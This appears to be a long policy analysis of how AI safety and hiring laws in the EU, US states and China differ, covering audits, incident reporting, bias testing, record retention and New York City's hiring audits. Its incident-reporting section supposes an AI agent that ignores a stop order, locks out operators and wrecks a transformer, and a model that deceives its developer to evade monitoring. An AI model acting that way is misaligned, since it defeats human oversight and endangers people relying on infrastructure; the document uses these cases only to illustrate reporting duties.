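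Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

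The auditor has to say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, and to assess the developer's internal controls. Incident reports come under another section, so the mandatory audit doesn't cover whether the developer filed them on time. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report. However, the auditor may recommend better procedures, and outsiders can compare the framework with the audit.

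California, by contrast, removed a planned audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In September 2026 the state enacted SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent assessors, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that a companion law creates a state registry for AI auditors and standards for their independence. The amended RAISE Act doesn't require an audit, only that developers describe how they use third parties.

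In Europe, outsiders examine the model itself. METR's template, which follows the code on this point, gives independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed. An evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus even though the developer fully followed its framework. The same firm could do both this evaluation and the Illinois audit and reuse much of the evidence, but it would still have to write two reports, because the two cover different subjects.

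### One incident, five reports

Incident reporting is the hardest test for a shared process because the reporting deadlines start running while the facts are still being gathered. Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and offers its model in all three states. A German electricity company uses an agent built on the model to maintain its software.

On Monday 1 March 2027, at 9:00 in the developer's local time, the electricity company reports that the agent ignored an order to stop, locked out the operators and wrecked a transformer. The developer confirms that its model was involved. On Tuesday at 15:00, the developer learns that a hospital patient was injured in the power cut. At 18:00 it discovers that the agent can still reach a second substation, which supplies an intensive care unit.

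| Report | Clock starts | Time allowed | Due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Monday, 9:00 | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March | The AI Office |
| All three states, imminent danger | Tuesday, 18:00 | 24 hours | Wednesday 3 March, 18:00 | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York | Tuesday, 15:00 | 72 hours | Friday 5 March, 15:00 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
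| Illinois | Tuesday, 15:00 | 72 hours | Friday 5 March, 15:00 | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General |
| California | Tuesday, 15:00 | 15 days | Wednesday 17 March | The Office of Emergency Services |

The European deadline comes first because the code allows only two days to report damage to critical infrastructure. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specifies that the disruption must be "serious and irreversible", which a wrecked transformer probably satisfies. ALLAI's (2025) summary of the code omits "irreversible", so a developer relying on it would report more incidents than the code requires.

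In California, New York and Illinois, an escaped agent becomes a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or harm large enough to count as a catastrophe. One broken transformer meets neither condition. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident in California, and from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred in New York and Illinois.

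A developer that files every report within 24 hours of learning the relevant facts will meet every deadline. Which law has the shortest deadline depends on the incident, so the developer can't just follow one law's timetable. If the agent had only injured somebody, the code would allow 15 days and New York would allow 72 hours.

Filing early with one regulator doesn't satisfy the others' requirements, either. If the developer reports to the AI Office on Monday evening, it has nothing to report to New York yet because it doesn't know of any injury. By Tuesday evening, it must write three more reports and announce an emergency. In other cases, the events that trigger a report differ even more.

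| Incident | EU code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent seriously injures one person | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Outside any test of this behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which raises the risk of catastrophe | No deadline unless it causes harm or a security breach | 15 days | 72 hours |

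A company's system for detecting incidents would miss the deceptive model if it were built only for the EU rules, and the theft if it were built only for the state laws. Even within SB 53, a theft of weights counts for incident reports only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while damage to property is enough under the act's whistleblower protections.

The reports' contents overlap more. The states ask for the date, a short plain statement of what happened and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Because their definitions match, a developer can use one explanation for all three. The EU code asks for much more. A comparison of reporting rules by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. Updates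 are due every four weeks. If the developer files on 3 March and resolves the matter on 20 April, it must send an update by 31 March and a final report by 19 June. The states let developers amend their reports but don't require it.

The developer could send its European report to every state, adding only the paragraph on why the incident qualifies, but its lawyers may hesitate. Samwald and colleagues say a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such assurance. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the report and is also the official who can sue. All three states exempt these reports from public records requests but may share them with other authorities.

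Developers can't yet send all their reports to one place. California runs its own portal, open to developers and the public through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. California, New York and Illinois may each accept reporting under a federal rule instead, if an agency designates one that is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required comparable outside audits. No general federal AI statute exists, and none of the three states' clauses covers foreign law, so a report filed with the EU can't replace one filed with Illinois.

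### No credit in Colorado

Colorado's new act drops almost all of the state's risk-management duties, including the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the scoring tool's vendor carried out every step of Article 9 and an employer in Denver then sent its rejection letters late, the vendor's risk file would be no defence for the employer. The act also creates no presumption in favour of a vendor that has such a file.

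The work can still be useful there, beyond telling employers about the tool's limitations. Davis Polk explains that the act leaves developers and employers open to claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws and divides liability between them by fault. A vendor is liable for harm from using the tool as intended and can't shift that liability to its customers by contract.

A risk process may also shorten the time it takes to fix a violation. If the Attorney General considers a cure possible, the company gets 60 days' notice. This right ends in 2030 and never covers knowing or repeated violations. A vendor that had already traced the fault with employment gaps, tested a repair and logged the results could fix the tool within that period. The same records could hurt a vendor that found the fault, calculated that €30,000 was less than €60,000 and kept selling, because they would show that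 the vendor knew about the fault.

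## Do any AI laws require what another law forbids?

AI laws can differ without conflicting. Colorado gives the scoring tool's vendor no credit for its European risk file, but it doesn't forbid the vendor to keep one. Consultants often claim that AI laws conflict directly, so that a company can obey one only by breaking another. If two laws did conflict that way, no shared control could satisfy both.

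Many complaints that AI laws conflict are about the cost of complying with all of them. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes Colorado's governor and attorney general on the problems that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" causes for technology companies. Fifty different notices would be expensive, but a company could send all fifty. The dispute over disclosing scores isn't a contradiction either, since Colorado's act exempts trade secrets. Four other possible conflicts are more serious.

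### Does testing for bias break privacy law?

A vendor can't easily find out whether its tool marks down applicants of Turkish descent without knowing which applicants those are. From 2 December 2027, Article 10 of the AI Act will require the vendor to take measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health or data that reveals ethnic origin.

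The ban has exceptions. One covers processing that EU or national law allows for reasons of substantial public interest, and the AI Act contains such a permission. The original Act gave it only to providers of high-risk systems. The EU's July 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The amendment also moved the permission out of the high-risk chapter, most of which the EU has postponed. Vendors can therefore test now, almost a year before they have to.

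Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job;
- technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects it, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
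- the company's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Under the first condition, the vendor should start by testing without data on anyone's real ethnicity. It can submit the same CV twice, once under a Turkish name and once under a German one, and compare the scores. That would show whether the tool reacts to names, but it would miss a tool that marks down postcodes where many families of Turkish descent live. To detect that, the vendor may need real ethnicity data.

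"Strictly necessary" can't sensibly mean as few people as possible, because a small sample can miss a real gap. Suppose the tool passes 32% of applicants of Turkish descent and 40% of the others. A standard significance test would detect that gap only about one time in five with 100 people in each group, and about four times in five with about 560.

The fourth condition seems to conflict with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to compare a hiring tool's results by race and sex, because an outside auditor is probably another party under Article 4a. But the city's rules let the auditor leave out people whose race is unknown, as long as the published summary includes their number. A German employer hiring for its New York office can therefore withhold its European applicants' ethnicity from the auditor and still get its audit.

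American law restricts how a vendor may correct the bias it finds. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or national origin, so the vendor can't add five points for every applicant of Turkish descent in Denver. But it can stop using postcodes, which corrects the bias in both places.

Testing for bias is therefore compatible with privacy law, although critics dispute how far the permission should extend. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to National Law Review. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary", but each company first decides for itself whether its processing meets that standard. The European Disability Forum objects in its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change makes sensitive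 data easier to use without placing stronger duties on developers and users. This is a fair description of the rule for deployers, since Article 4a lets the Berlin employer test for bias but expressly creates no duty to do so.

### Can a company keep records and erase them?

Both the AI Act and Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) set minimum periods for keeping records. The Colorado act uses the same period for developers and deployers but starts it at a different point for each.

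| Rule | What the company keeps | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider | Technical documentation and quality-management records | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| AI Act, provider and deployer | The system's automatic logs, where they control them | Six months |
| Colorado, developer | Records that show compliance, such as version numbers and update notices | Three years after creating the record |
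| Colorado, deployer | Records that show compliance | Three years after the decision |

The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data "no longer than is necessary" for their purposes, and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases. These rules do not conflict with the AI Act's retention periods. The ten-year rule mostly covers documents about the system, and the six-month rule for logs applies unless EU privacy law provides otherwise. The right to erasure also has an exception for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep.

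That exception doesn't cover Colorado's law. Suppose a German employer's recruiters in Berlin handle applications for a post in Denver, and on 15 March 2027 they reject a woman who lives in Berlin. The GDPR applies because the employer is established in Germany. Colorado's act applies too, because its definition of a consumer includes anyone a company doing business in the state evaluates for an opportunity there. German employers often delete rejected applicants' files after about six months, when the usual time limits for discrimination claims have passed. Here that would be mid-September 2027, but Colorado requires the employer to keep some record until 15 March 2030.

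The employer can probably satisfy both Colorado's act and the GDPR. Colorado requires only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", so the employer could delete the CV and keep the date, the tool's version, the letter and the outcome of any review. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that complying with a foreign law can be a legitimate interest, which the company must weigh against the person's rights. The GDPR also lets companies keep data they need for legal claims. But a very thin record may not prove that the reasons in the letter were true, and no court has ruled on this combination, so the answer is uncertain. Colorado's act excuses companies from disclosures that federal law prohibits, but it has no similar clause for European law.

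The EU's own Act also contains a possible conflict. The amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data the office considers necessary to check their compliance. Such an order could cover a bias-testing file that Article 4a requires the company to delete. The AI Office can avoid the conflict by accepting aggregate results instead of the file, since a table of pass rates for large groups does not identify anyone.

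Court orders can create a sharper conflict than any of these statutes. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. The duty to preserve new output ended that September. Until then, no retention setting was certain to satisfy both the order and a European user's request for erasure.

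### What may a chatbot say in China and elsewhere?

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid output that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. They also forbid terrorist propaganda, obscenity and other material that many countries restrict. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

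Developers can't avoid this conflict by making a model refuse every political question. A test that the Chinese standards committee TC260 published in February 2024 called for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set had to include questions about China's political system and history. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

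Free-speech law in other countries rarely conflicts with China's restrictions, because it mostly limits governments and doesn't require companies to answer users' questions. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by activists who objected that the Chinese search engine Baidu left pro-democracy works out of its results in the United States, holding that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices. A company could therefore offer the American public a model with Chinese restrictions.

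The same reasoning applies to newer bans on AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create realistic images of this kind of identifiable people, including systems whose makers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Minnesota banned similar "nudification" tools from 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued under the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an injunction on 4 September because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and xAI has appealed. Even if xAI won, the ruling would only stop Minnesota from punishing it, so the company could still block such images everywhere and comply with EU law.

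The Chinese rules contradict the US government's rules for buying AI. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only large language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that put historical accuracy first. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, an accurate account of the killings would violate the Chinese rules, while a refusal or an evasive answer would fail the federal standard, so no single configuration can satisfy both. The contradiction does little harm, though, because the order applies only to federal purchases, and a company can sell agencies a different version from the one it offers in China.

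### Does Washington forbid what Colorado requires?

A company can't avoid a conflict between federal and state law by using separate versions, since both laws apply to the same applicant in Denver. If the laws did conflict, a court could resolve it, because valid federal law overrides state law. The company would then have only one valid law to obey, although it might wait a long time to learn which.

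The second presidential order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, is an attempt to bring about such rulings. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers excessive or inconsistent with federal priorities, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and Colorado's was the only law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order doesn't repeal any state law, and the president has no power to do so by order. Congress could override the states but has passed no general AI statute.

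The order separately directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1 July 2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a law such as Colorado's. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the document as guidance, not a rule, but notes that its theory could substantially affect state laws.

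Under the FTC's own text, a company may avoid deceiving people by truthfully describing what its model aims to do, so there is a way to satisfy both sides even if the FTC's theory is right. Colorado's current act hardly requires any steering. It calls for notices, explanations, records and human review, and the right to correct personal data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The vendor can leave the applicant's score of 41 unchanged and explain it. EPIC (2026) goes further in its comments on the proposal, arguing that obeying a state's AI law isn't deceptive at all and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws.

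xAI's lawsuit concerns the Constitution. It sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, arguing that the 2024 act burdened its speech and forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined on 24 April with an equal-protection argument. The 2024 act required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity. Employers would adjust their tools to avoid liability, the government argued, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". If that is right, the act pushed companies to do what the Constitution forbids the state to require.

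No court has decided whether it is right. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which runs to mid-November, shows only one order that affects companies. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved the parties' joint request to suspend enforcement while xAI prepared its motion for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, so it protects companies under the new act. The attorney general may not investigate or pursue violations up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction motion.

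If an employer sends a rejection letter late in January 2027 and the court rules on 1 March, the attorney general can't pursue the employer over that letter even after enforcement begins. But the order doesn't stop applicants from suing under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, so the employer still has a reason to keep its records.

xAI must file its motion within 28 days of the final adoption of Colorado's rules. The deadline would be 17 December if the adoption on 19 November counts as final. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, because the new act contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption that the lawsuit attacked. The new act may not cover xAI's chatbot, Grok, because it excludes general chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, as long as an acceptable-use policy prohibits such use.

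| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Order of July 2025 on model neutrality | In force | Conditions for those that sell language models to federal agencies |
| Order of December 2025 on state laws | In force | Nothing directly, because it instructs federal agencies |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed on 1 July 2026 | No new duty, but a warning about how the FTC reads existing law |
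| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it took effect | Nothing |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notices, records and human review, with state enforcement suspended |
| xAI's constitutional claims | Undecided | Nothing |

The dispute between the federal government and Colorado is therefore political, though it includes an unresolved lawsuit. An employer in Denver can obey every existing federal and state rule, but it may be preparing for a state act that a court later blocks.

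### When separate versions fail

Companies usually escape a contradiction by serving each territory with a different version. Let *x* be a single case, such as one applicant or one question to a chatbot, and let L(x) be the set of laws that apply to it. Different versions solve the problem if, for every *x*,

⋂ S_r ≠ ∅, taken over all laws *r* in L(x)

A company can therefore comply with two laws that completely contradict each other, as long as no single case falls under both. The Tiananmen question is an example, since the person asking is either a member of the Chinese public or an American official at work. To see where versions might fail, the company has to check what brings a case under each law.

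| Law | What can bring a case under it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider offers the system in the EU, or somebody uses its output there |
| GDPR | The company is established in the EU, or offers goods or services to people there |
| Colorado's ADMT act | The applicant lives in Colorado, or the job is there |
| China's generative AI measures | The service is open to the public in mainland China |

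These triggers don't all depend on where the user is. The GDPR can apply to a company's activities abroad, and Colorado's act can apply to a job advertisement seen in Berlin. Software that chooses a version by the visitor's location will miss both cases. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR almost untouched, so a company can't argue that complying with the Act excuses it from the GDPR.

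A company in Hamburg that runs a chatbot for the public in Shanghai can easily give Chinese users a version that follows Chinese content rules. But China's measures also require the company to report users who use the service for illegal activities, which may include asking the chatbot to write a pamphlet calling for the end of one-party rule. The GDPR protects those users too, because it covers the company's data processing wherever its users live. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies processing only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state. A foreign authority's demand doesn't by itself justify handing over personal data, and the exceptions that allow transfers outside the EU fit this case poorly.

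Chinese law requires the report, and the GDPR very probably forbids it. Making a second version of the chatbot doesn't help, because both laws apply to the same report about the same person. Storing no names or account details wouldn't avoid the conflict either, because China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters content, require providers to verify users' real identity. The company would have to either set up a separate Chinese business that makes its own decisions about user data, so that the GDPR no longer applies to the report, or stay out of the Chinese market.

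## How should safety controls be built when the laws differ?

When AI laws conflict, a company can usually stay in every market by choosing one of three designs. It can follow the strictest rule everywhere, build a separate version for each place, or use one shared system with different settings for each place.

### Following the strictest rule everywhere

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft announced it would give consumers worldwide the regulation's main rights, such as seeing, correcting and deleting their data. This approach suits nested requirements, where meeting the strictest one also satisfies the others. For example, the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law points to version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines for online notices. An employer that builds all its notices to that version only has to test one template, and applicants elsewhere lose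 nothing.

Sometimes the strictest rule costs more than it saves. Suppose the employer offers Colorado's human review to every rejected applicant, including people who have no right to it. If *N* such people are rejected each year, 3% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the extra work is 0.015*N* hours. Limiting the offer by place might take 200 hours of programming, spread over four years, and 40 hours of upkeep a year, which makes 90 hours a year. The universal offer is cheaper as long as

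0.015*N* < 90

which means fewer than 6,000 rejections. Above that, the employer pays extra for generosity, though it may also recover some good applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected.

When a law has a test for whether it applies, the strict choice is to act as if it does, for example by sending California's notices even though recruiters read every file. Some requirements add to each other, such as China's visible label and California's hidden disclosure, and often none of them is the strictest.

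### Separate versions and withheld products

Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook, by contrast, would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach.

Contradictory requirements call for separate versions, but every safety repair then has to reach every version. If a team has a 2% chance of forgetting a repair in any one version, the chance that at least one of five versions goes without it is

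1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

Withholding the product is the extreme form of this strategy. Meta launched its social network Threads in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until that December. In 2024 Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them there the following spring. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family excluded companies based in the EU.

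Employers can also respond to a law by dropping a tool where the law applies. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, found an employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants no longer face the tool's mistakes, but they may still face mistakes by human reviewers. According to the study, no law requires employers to disclose bias among those reviewers.

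### The scoring tool with shared parts

The third strategy borrows the Unified Control Framework's idea that each law needs its own configuration of a control, and applies it to software. Suppose the employer in Los Angeles, Denver and Berlin also hires in New York City, and the scoring tool rejects everyone below 60 automatically, so that all the laws apply. The employer builds three shared parts with the same defaults everywhere:

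- The **log** records each applicant's data, score, the factors behind it, the tool's version and the outcome, and keeps them for at least six months.
- The **notices** service tells every applicant, "We use an AI system to score applications and decide who gets an interview. Ask here for more information." It can add paragraphs for particular places.
- The **review queue** lets any rejected applicant send new facts to a trained recruiter who took no part in the rejection and can reverse it. She gets no help from AI and gives written reasons. The employer confirms each request within 10 days and answers within 28, because the GDPR generally allows one month and February is short.

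Most of the queue's defaults come from Colorado law. The table lists the employer's main duties to applicants. For each control, it also gives the evidence that the control operated and a test of whether it works. The AI Act duties start on 2 December 2027.

| Requirement | Shared part | Local setting | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: notice before collecting data | Notices | Full Californian text | Time-stamped copy | Apply as a Californian and check that the notice appears before the CV upload |
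| California: answer to an access request | Log | Reply template, 45 days | Request and reply | Send a trial request and look for each required item |
| California: human appeal, if the hiring exception fails | Review queue | None | Reviewer's record | Appeal against an invented rejection that is plainly wrong |
| Colorado: notice before use | Notices | None | Dated copy | Check that the notice was online before the first score |
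| Colorado: letter after a rejection | Log | Letter template, 30 days, two delivery methods | Letter and proof of delivery | Recalculate the stated reasons for a sample of letters |
| Colorado: correction of wrong data | Review queue | List of outside data holders | Request and corrected record | Plant a wrong date in a trial CV and ask for a correction |
| Colorado: human review on request | Review queue | None | Times and written reasons | Submit new facts that should change the outcome |
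| Colorado: records for three years | Log | Short record with a later deletion date | The record | Reconstruct an old decision from the record alone |
| New York City: yearly bias audit | Log | Outside auditor, public summary | Audit report | Recalculate the results at the real cut-off of 60 |
| New York City: notice ten business days ahead | Notices | Waiting period, qualifications assessed | Dated copy | Compare the date with that of the first score |
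| GDPR: information about the logic | Notices | Paragraph on logic and consequences | Time-stamped copy | Ask five people what happens to a score of 59 |
| GDPR: human intervention | Review queue | None | Reviewer's record | Contest an invented rejection from Berlin |
| GDPR: deletion of data no longer needed | Log | Deletion date for Germany | Deletion record | Search for a deleted applicant |
| AI Act: telling applicants about the system | Notices | None | Time-stamped copy | Check that the notice reached every applicant |
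| AI Act: trained overseers | Review queue | Named people who can stop the tool | Training records, duty list | Feed in faulty scores and time the stop |
| AI Act: logs for six months | Log | None | The logs | Retrieve a log from five months ago |
| AI Act: explanation on request | Log | Reply template | Request and reply | Compare the reply with the recorded factors |

The list of outside data holders comes from Colorado's October draft. Crenshaw objects that employers would have only 15 days to name every third party that holds the relevant data. The final text may differ on this point.

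With the defaults fixed in advance, a duty counts as met unaided if an inspector from the place that imposes it would accept the default without an added template, date or person. By this test, the shared parts meet six of the 17 duties, or 35%. The review queue meets three of its five, the notices service two of its five, and the log only one of its seven, although the log supplies facts for nearly every duty.

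A crosswalk that linked each duty to a shared part would show 17 matches out of 17. The lower figure, six out of 17, also depends on how finely the reader divides the duties. Splitting Colorado's letter into the decision, the reasons, the score and the applicant's rights would add three duties that need settings, lowering the share to six out of 20. The list also omits the vendor's duties and the employer's risk assessments. Adding those would lower the share further, because a log can't replace a signed attestation.

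Deletion dates have to be set locally. Deleting every file after six months works in Berlin, but US federal law requires employers to keep job applications for at least a year.

### What a change in one law costs

The amount of work a change requires depends on which column of the table it affects. If Colorado changes the wording of its rejection letter, the employer edits one template and repeats one test. If the employer changes the log, for example because a new version of the tool no longer reports the factors behind a score, it must repeat all seven tests that rely on the log, and the letters, access replies and explanations will probably fail.

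The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules changed when the four AI Act duties start but not what they require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". An employer that had already built to the old rules therefore loses little from the delay, though anyone who hoped for lighter rules will be disappointed.

Controls used to meet several laws are hard to remove when one law is repealed. If a court permanently blocks Colorado's act, the employer can drop the letter and the three-year record but must keep the review queue, which is also used for California and Berlin. Parts of the queue, such as the ban on help from AI, are there only because of Colorado. The employer will know what it can safely remove only if someone has recorded which law required each default. It should also consider whether a feature is worth keeping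 even if no law requires it.

### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

All of this assumes that a system that meets the legal requirements is safer than one that doesn't. New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of this assumption because the city has enforced it since July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they have posted a summary of the audit on their website and given the required notices.

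New York City's AI hiring law has a scope test like California's. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies when an employer relies only on a hiring tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Fisher Phillips says that employers whose managers play the predominant role in hiring decisions can properly treat themselves as not covered.

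*Null Compliance* measured how many employers had posted audits and notices. In late 2023, 155 students each acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for them. Across 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others had decided that theirs was out of scope. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was mainly companies that hire graduates of one university, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent by email. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

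A larger study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours to find 116 audits in 44 reports, covering the period to November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. The study found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year.

The usual measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of *a* known applicants from a group advanced and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must be between

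s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8, and 50 more applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and none advanced, the rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were Black and advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Under the extreme worst-case assumption, 70% of the testable ratios might really be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

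Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 audit of the city's work by the New York State Comptroller. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Enforcement may now change, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations, with algorithmic decisions among its early targets.

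None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell, because they don't know which employers use the tools.

### How a control can pass its test and stop working

The New York audits show how a safeguard can become mere paperwork. Regulators can't observe fairness directly, so they ask for a number related to it. The number is informative as long as nobody is trying to improve it. Once a company has to publish the number, it looks for the easiest way to make it acceptable, which may have nothing to do with fairness.

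For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144*, by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for an auditing company, showed that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the median score is 50, and half of each group scores above it. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 60, and 30 men and 10 women do, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's, and the audit doesn't detect the difference.

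When an employer has too little historical data, the law allows an audit to use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on sex, so such an audit will come out well however the real tool behaves.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the reports that *Null Compliance* collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers mostly published good results. But in Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

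The scoring tool's review queue could fail in the same way. If the employer sets its recruiters a target of six minutes per file, some will leave files open without reading them, and the log will still show that they met the target. The invented rejections in the table's last column are meant to catch this, because a recruiter can pass that test only by reading the file. The test works only while recruiters can't recognise the invented cases.

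### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

Security certification has existed for longer, and researchers have studied how it relates to actual harm. The results are mixed, partly because organisations choose whether to get certified.

The British government reports that organisations with the controls from its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. These controls, such as installing updates and limiting administrator accounts, are sensible and surely explain some of the difference. But a company that gets certified was probably more careful to begin with, and a simple comparison can't separate the two effects.

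Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal with independent ratings of their safety. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little checking. A competing scheme with stricter requirements did somewhat better.

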